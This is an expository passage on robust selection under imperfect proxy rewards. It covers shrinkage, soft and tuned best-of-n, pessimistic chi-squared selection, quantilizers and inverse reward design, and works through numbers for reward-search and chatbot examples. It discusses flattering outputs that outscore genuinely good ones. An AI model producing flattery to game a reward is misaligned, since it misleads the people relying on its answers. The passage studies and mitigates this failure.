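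In REvolve, shrinkage would mostly affect policies from the last generation. Their ratings have noise of about 98 points, so shrinkage keeps 34% of their lead over the average, compared with 50% for an older policy with noise of 70 points. If an older policy is rated 150 points above average, a policy from the last generation would have to be rated 222 points above average to beat it.

That could underrate the newcomer, because the last generation may really be better. Suppose its policies average 40 points above the earlier ones. The designer should then shrink their ratings towards +40 instead of zero. A newcomer at +180 becomes +87 instead of +61, enough to beat the older policy's +75.

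Shrinkage corrects only chance error, so it won't reveal that raters have misjudged a car.

### Soft and tuned selection

Soft best-of-n gives every candidate in the pool some chance of selection. It picks candidate i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Soft best-of-n chooses at random when λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. In a large pool, it closely approximates the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/λ. That policy has the highest expected proxy score for its distance from the reference, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the true objective V.

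In Gans's example, where 2% of outputs are flattering and score slightly higher than the good ones, a moderate λ works best. With a very large pool, the mean true value is 0.824 at λ = 10, peaks at 0.862 near λ = 29 and falls to 0.784 at λ = 100. Ordinary best-of-n reaches at most 0.844.

Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the best setting. A slight increase in λ changes the mean true value by an amount equal to the covariance between true value and score among the outputs that the rule picks:

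$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(V, r)$$

A stronger preference for higher-scoring outputs helps as long as those outputs are still better on average. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles, then solves for the point where the gain from strengthening that preference falls to zero. For ordinary best-of-n, it solves a similar equation for the pool size n. It can also tune best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the pool size varies at random around a chosen average.

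HedgeTune needs proxy scores and true scores for a sample of candidates, but only once. If the true value falls before it rises, HedgeTune finds the worst setting instead of the best. If the curve turns twice, as in the driving example with a rare glitch, only one of the two turning points is a peak. A designer should therefore compare the true value at the setting HedgeTune finds with the true value at a few other settings.

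Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy accurate except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed its relation to true quality. When the reversal was confined to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for pools of about 50 or more answers. They then tested small proxies trained on labels from a larger reward model, whose scores also served as the true reward. Where the true score rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak without the later decline. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to choose answers at random.

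A simpler option is to cap the pool size. Gui and colleagues used half of a task's questions to check whether the four top-rated answers to each question were worse than average. If they were, the researchers used the same questions to choose a smaller pool size and the other half to test whether it helped. This did about as well as a form of soft best-of-n. It also requires known correct answers, which in a driving search would mean careful independent tests of many policies.

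### Pessimistic selection

An error that is small on average can be large after selection. Suppose 1% of candidates score 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and all other scores are exact. The root-mean-square error on random candidates, ε, is only 0.05, but a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated candidate.

More generally, best-of-n is at most n times as likely as a random draw to pick any particular candidate. The mean squared error after selection is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most √n · ε, which is 0.5 for a pool of 100.

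Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this growth is a real danger. For some combinations of generator, proxy and truth, the loss from best-of-n does grow roughly with √n. Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, is selection with a chi-squared penalty. It works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidates and use their scores to set a threshold.
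2. Draw a second pool and go through it one candidate at a time.
3. Accept each candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and return the first one accepted.

With a chi-squared penalty, a candidate that exceeds the threshold by twice as much as another is only twice as likely to win. With a KL penalty, the advantage grows exponentially with the score. The chi-squared penalty also limits evaluator error directly. If D is a policy's chi-squared distance from the reference, as Huang and colleagues define it, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most √(1 + 2D) · ε.

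How close selection can come to an excellent policy depends on how often the generator already produces that policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues call this coverage and measure it with a number C. If the excellent policy picks at random from the best 2% of candidates, C is 1/0.02 = 50. With β set to about ε/√C, the loss from pessimistic selection is at most a constant times √C · ε. No rule that uses only the scores and the candidates' probabilities can guarantee a loss below a quarter of √C · ε, so the guarantee for pessimistic selection is the best possible up to a constant factor.

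For best-of-n with an ideal pool size, the corresponding bound shrinks only with ε to the power 2/3. If the proxy's error falls to an eighth, the bound falls to a quarter for best-of-n but to an eighth for pessimistic selection. Best-of-n can match the faster rate under the stricter coverage condition that no output of the excellent policy is too rare under the reference policy.

With a fixed penalty, the guarantee also doesn't weaken as the pool grows. Actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. On school mathematics problems, where code could check the answers, accuracy under best-of-n rose and later fell as the pool grew, while accuracy under pessimistic selection levelled off.

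Applying this to REvolve would be difficult. The designer would have to know C and ε to set the penalty, and the candidates would have to be independent draws from one source. REvolve also trains only 112 policies, whereas with C = 50 and ε = 0.05 the required number of draws is about 140 multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor, which probably make it much larger.

### Letting the scores set the amount of caution

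Selection that is too pessimistic makes poor use of a good evaluator. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) therefore adjust the penalty for each question. They scale the scores so that the maximum is 1 and assume that the share of candidates within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). Only 1 candidate in 10,000 is within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 0.25, but more than half are when κ = 4.

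Their analysis favours bold selection when κ is small, because high-scoring candidates are rare and a cautious rule would seldom pick one, and pessimism when κ is large. The method estimates κ from the highest scores in the pool, then uses a penalty between KL and chi-squared. Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference evaluations across a range of models.

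This method is appealing because it needs no true scores, but without them it can't detect an error that all raters share. The danger of heavy-tailed error depends on how far the scores are from the truth, and κ describes only how they are distributed. A small search would also estimate κ poorly. With the top 11 of 112 ratings, the estimate has a standard error of about 30%, even if the ratings contain no noise.

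### Drawing at random from the top

Another cautious rule ranks the candidates by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 under the name quantilizer. Its guarantee is easy to derive. The rule makes no candidate more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, so for any harm whose cost is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\text{cost}]$$

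Suppose one in 1,000 of the policies that GPT-4's reward functions produce has a dangerous flaw that raters can't see. Choosing at random from the top-rated 10% carries at most a 1% chance of picking such a policy. Choosing the highest-rated of 112 policies could raise that chance to as much as 10.6%, if the flaw makes the car look excellent.

The best of 10 has the same tenfold limit on risk as a quantilizer that draws at random from the top 10%, but it scores lower on average, at the 91st percentile rather than the 95th. The quantilizer needs a larger pool to reach that higher average.

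The guarantee is useful only if the reference is already fairly safe. If 30% of the policies that GPT-4's reward functions produce are dangerous, every selected policy could be dangerous under a tenfold limit. The guarantee also assumes that policies are drawn from the reference, but REvolve draws from it only in its first generation.

Gans's three outputs allow a comparison of these rules. The table gives the mean true value of the chosen output when each rule has its best setting. Except for best-of-n, the pool is very large. In the last column, the flattering output scores 1.00 instead of 0.64:

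| Rule | Flattering output scores 0.64 | Flattering output scores 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n (n = 4) | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Soft best-of-n, raw scores (KL penalty) | 0.862 | 0.754 |
| Pessimistic selection (chi-squared penalty) | 0.878 | 0.834 |
| Random draw from the top 51% | 0.880 | 0.880 |

A random output is worth 0.743, so the KL penalty provides almost no benefit when the flattering output is badly overrated. With percentiles in place of raw scores, as in HedgeTune, soft best-of-n would reach about 0.83 in both columns. The random draw from the top 51% does best because nearly half of the outputs in this example are good. Drawing from the top 10% would give 0.80, and drawing from the top 2% would give 0.40. Finding the best setting for any of these rules requires some knowledge of the true values.

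### Treating the given reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method by which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer what a designer wants, assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If R̃ is the given reward function and w a candidate for the true objective, the model is

$$P(\tilde{R} \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(k \cdot \text{value, by } w\text{, of the behaviour that } \tilde{R} \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

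where k expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate objective. If two objectives imply the same behaviour throughout training, the given reward function can't distinguish them, and the agent should take both seriously.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious agent in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer expected a map of dirt and grass and wrote a reward function that ignored lava, which then covered 5% of the test maps. An agent that followed the reward function literally could drive through the lava. The cautious agent sampled several plausible objectives and chose the path with the best worst-case value across them. It entered lava less often, even in a harder version where it had no label for lava and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake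 lava for the target.

The same reasoning applies to the two invented cars. The clips seldom show busy crossings, so the designer can't tell from the ratings how much late braking there should count. If late braking doesn't matter there, car A is worth 70 and car B 69. If it does, car A is worth 60 and car B 68. A cautious designer compares the worst cases and picks car B.

This works only if the designer includes "crossings matter" among the possibilities. As with the minimum score in an ensemble, the worst case depends on where each objective's zero is set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring every objective relative to typical behaviour in training.

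### The price of caution

A cautious rule avoids unfamiliar outcomes whether they are good or bad. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Shrinkage also lowers the score of an excellent policy that few people have judged, and a quantilizer often doesn't choose the best candidate even when the ratings are right.

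In the driving example without the rare glitch, the top-rated of 112 policies is truly about 126 points better than a random policy, while a random pick from the top 11 is only about 86 points better. With the glitch, the top-rated policy is 51 points better than a random policy and the pick from the top 11 is about 79 points better. Cautious selection therefore loses 40 points without the glitch and gains 28 with it. It is better on average only if the designer thinks the probability of such a glitch is above about 59%.

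Random selection also works better for a chatbot than for a reward search. A chatbot answers many questions, so good and bad draws average out. A designer who picks one car gets only one draw, and would do better to retest all 11 finalists than to choose one at random.

Asking the designer can also avoid some of the loss. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extended inverse reward design to a simulated car that must merge into another lane. The system keeps a set of plausible objectives and looks for the traffic situation in which the designer's response would narrow them down most. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the reward function.

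In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, presenting situations where the policies behaved differently led to fewer violations in held-out traffic situations than presenting random or crowded ones. Code counted the violations, which included collisions and leaving the road. Many of the situations the system proposed looked easy, and in some the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any coded rule. A reward search could likewise show raters videos of its finalists in situations where they behave differently, such as a busy crossing for cars A and B.
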